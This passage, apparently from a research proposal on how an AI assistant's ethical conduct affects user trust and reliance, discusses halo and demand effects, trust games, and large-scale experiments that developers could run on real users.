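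Self-interest can affect the scales in the same way. In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a robot called Nao gave players unequal support in a game. Participants rated Nao's performance 5.00 when the unfairness favoured them and 4.38 when it favoured the other player, Shutter. They could also mark a quality as not applicable to the robot, and they did so about eight times as often for moral qualities as for performance. The average score for moral trust therefore comes mostly from people who think a robot can have morals, and they may not be typical.

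Researchers can partly fix this by analysing each item separately and by adding items that conduct shouldn't affect, such as response speed, which can be kept the same in every clip. If the ethical assistant still scores higher for speed, the ratings show a halo effect, and its competence scores are suspect to about the same degree.

Even a perfect rating of trust wouldn't show what people do. The University of Basel's *Conversing with chatbots* describes a study that found competence and integrity important for trust in a chatbot called Conversea, but participants only read sample conversations and imagined using it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a better method, in which people report their trust after each problem and researchers measure how often they switch to the AI's answer on the next problem after first disagreeing with it. It also notes that a person's general tendency to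 trust didn't predict reliance in earlier studies. The experiment proposed here should put questionnaires at the end, where they can help explain people's behaviour without influencing it.

### Guessing the purpose of the study

People who watch an assistant refuse to commit fraud and then rate how much they trust it can probably guess what the researchers are looking for, and may answer accordingly. Psychologists call this a demand effect. It is especially likely when people rate the same system before and after a change, as they did in one of the studies by Myers and Everett.

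Paying participants for correct answers makes them less likely to say what they think the researchers want to hear, since doing so then costs them money. Researchers can also put the clip of the AI behaving well among several ordinary ones and present it as an introduction to the assistant. They shouldn't present the two parts as separate studies of different assistants, because participants would then have no reason to carry their trust over from one to the other. The assistant's name and appearance have to stay the same throughout.

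Researchers can measure how strong the demand effect could be by telling one extra group that they expect people to rely more on the assistant after seeing its good conduct, and telling another group that they expect the opposite. If these hints hardly change how much wrong advice people accept, participants' unspoken guesses about what the researchers expect are unlikely to explain the main result.

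Trust games, like the investment game in which some of the candidates were bots, measure trust without ratings. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had people in six countries play one with real money after talking to a chatbot. The same humanlike design could raise trust in one country and lower it in another. Making the chatbot more humanlike did not change how competent it seemed.

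A trust game would be a good way to check that the clips created a moral impression. If people don't hand more money to the ethical assistant than to the unethical one, the clips failed, and there is no point in looking for the impression's effects. But the game can't replace the factual questions, because a player may rightly trust the assistant to return her money and still doubt what it says about tax. The variation between countries is a reason to run the main experiment in more than one, because an average near zero could hide a rise in one country and a fall in another.

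### Tests that only developers can run

Laboratory participants know that they are in a study, and most have never used the assistant before. A company with millions of users could instead test the effect on people who are asking real questions. When new users sign up, it could show a random half a short account of the assistant's good conduct and the other half an equally long account of something neutral, such as keyboard shortcuts. It could also vary how often the assistant volunteers an ethical warning and see how the same users behave when they ask about other things.

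Companies can't see whether a user acts on an answer, but they can see whether she opens the sources it cites, questions it or asks for confirmation. In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, users questioned an answer or asked for confirmation in 28.7% of their replies. To detect a drop of one percentage point, a company would need about 32,000 users in each group, counting one reply from each. A study of that size is far beyond most university budgets but easy for a large developer.

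Establishing how accurate the answers were is harder. A company can't ethically give people wrong tax dates to see whether they notice. It would have to rely on the mistakes its assistant makes anyway, have experts find them afterwards in a sample of conversations, and compare how often the two groups had challenged them. Users would need to consent to this use of their conversations, and those who consent may trust the company more than those who don't. Mistakes in code are easier to find, because no expert is needed to see that a program fails to run. But users can see that too, so the results may not hold for tax.

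The company would also have a stake in the result. If stories about an assistant's good character make people use it more and check it less, the marketing department may consider the experiment a success. Outside researchers should therefore agree with the company on what to measure and how to analyze it before the company collects any data, and they should have the right to publish the result.
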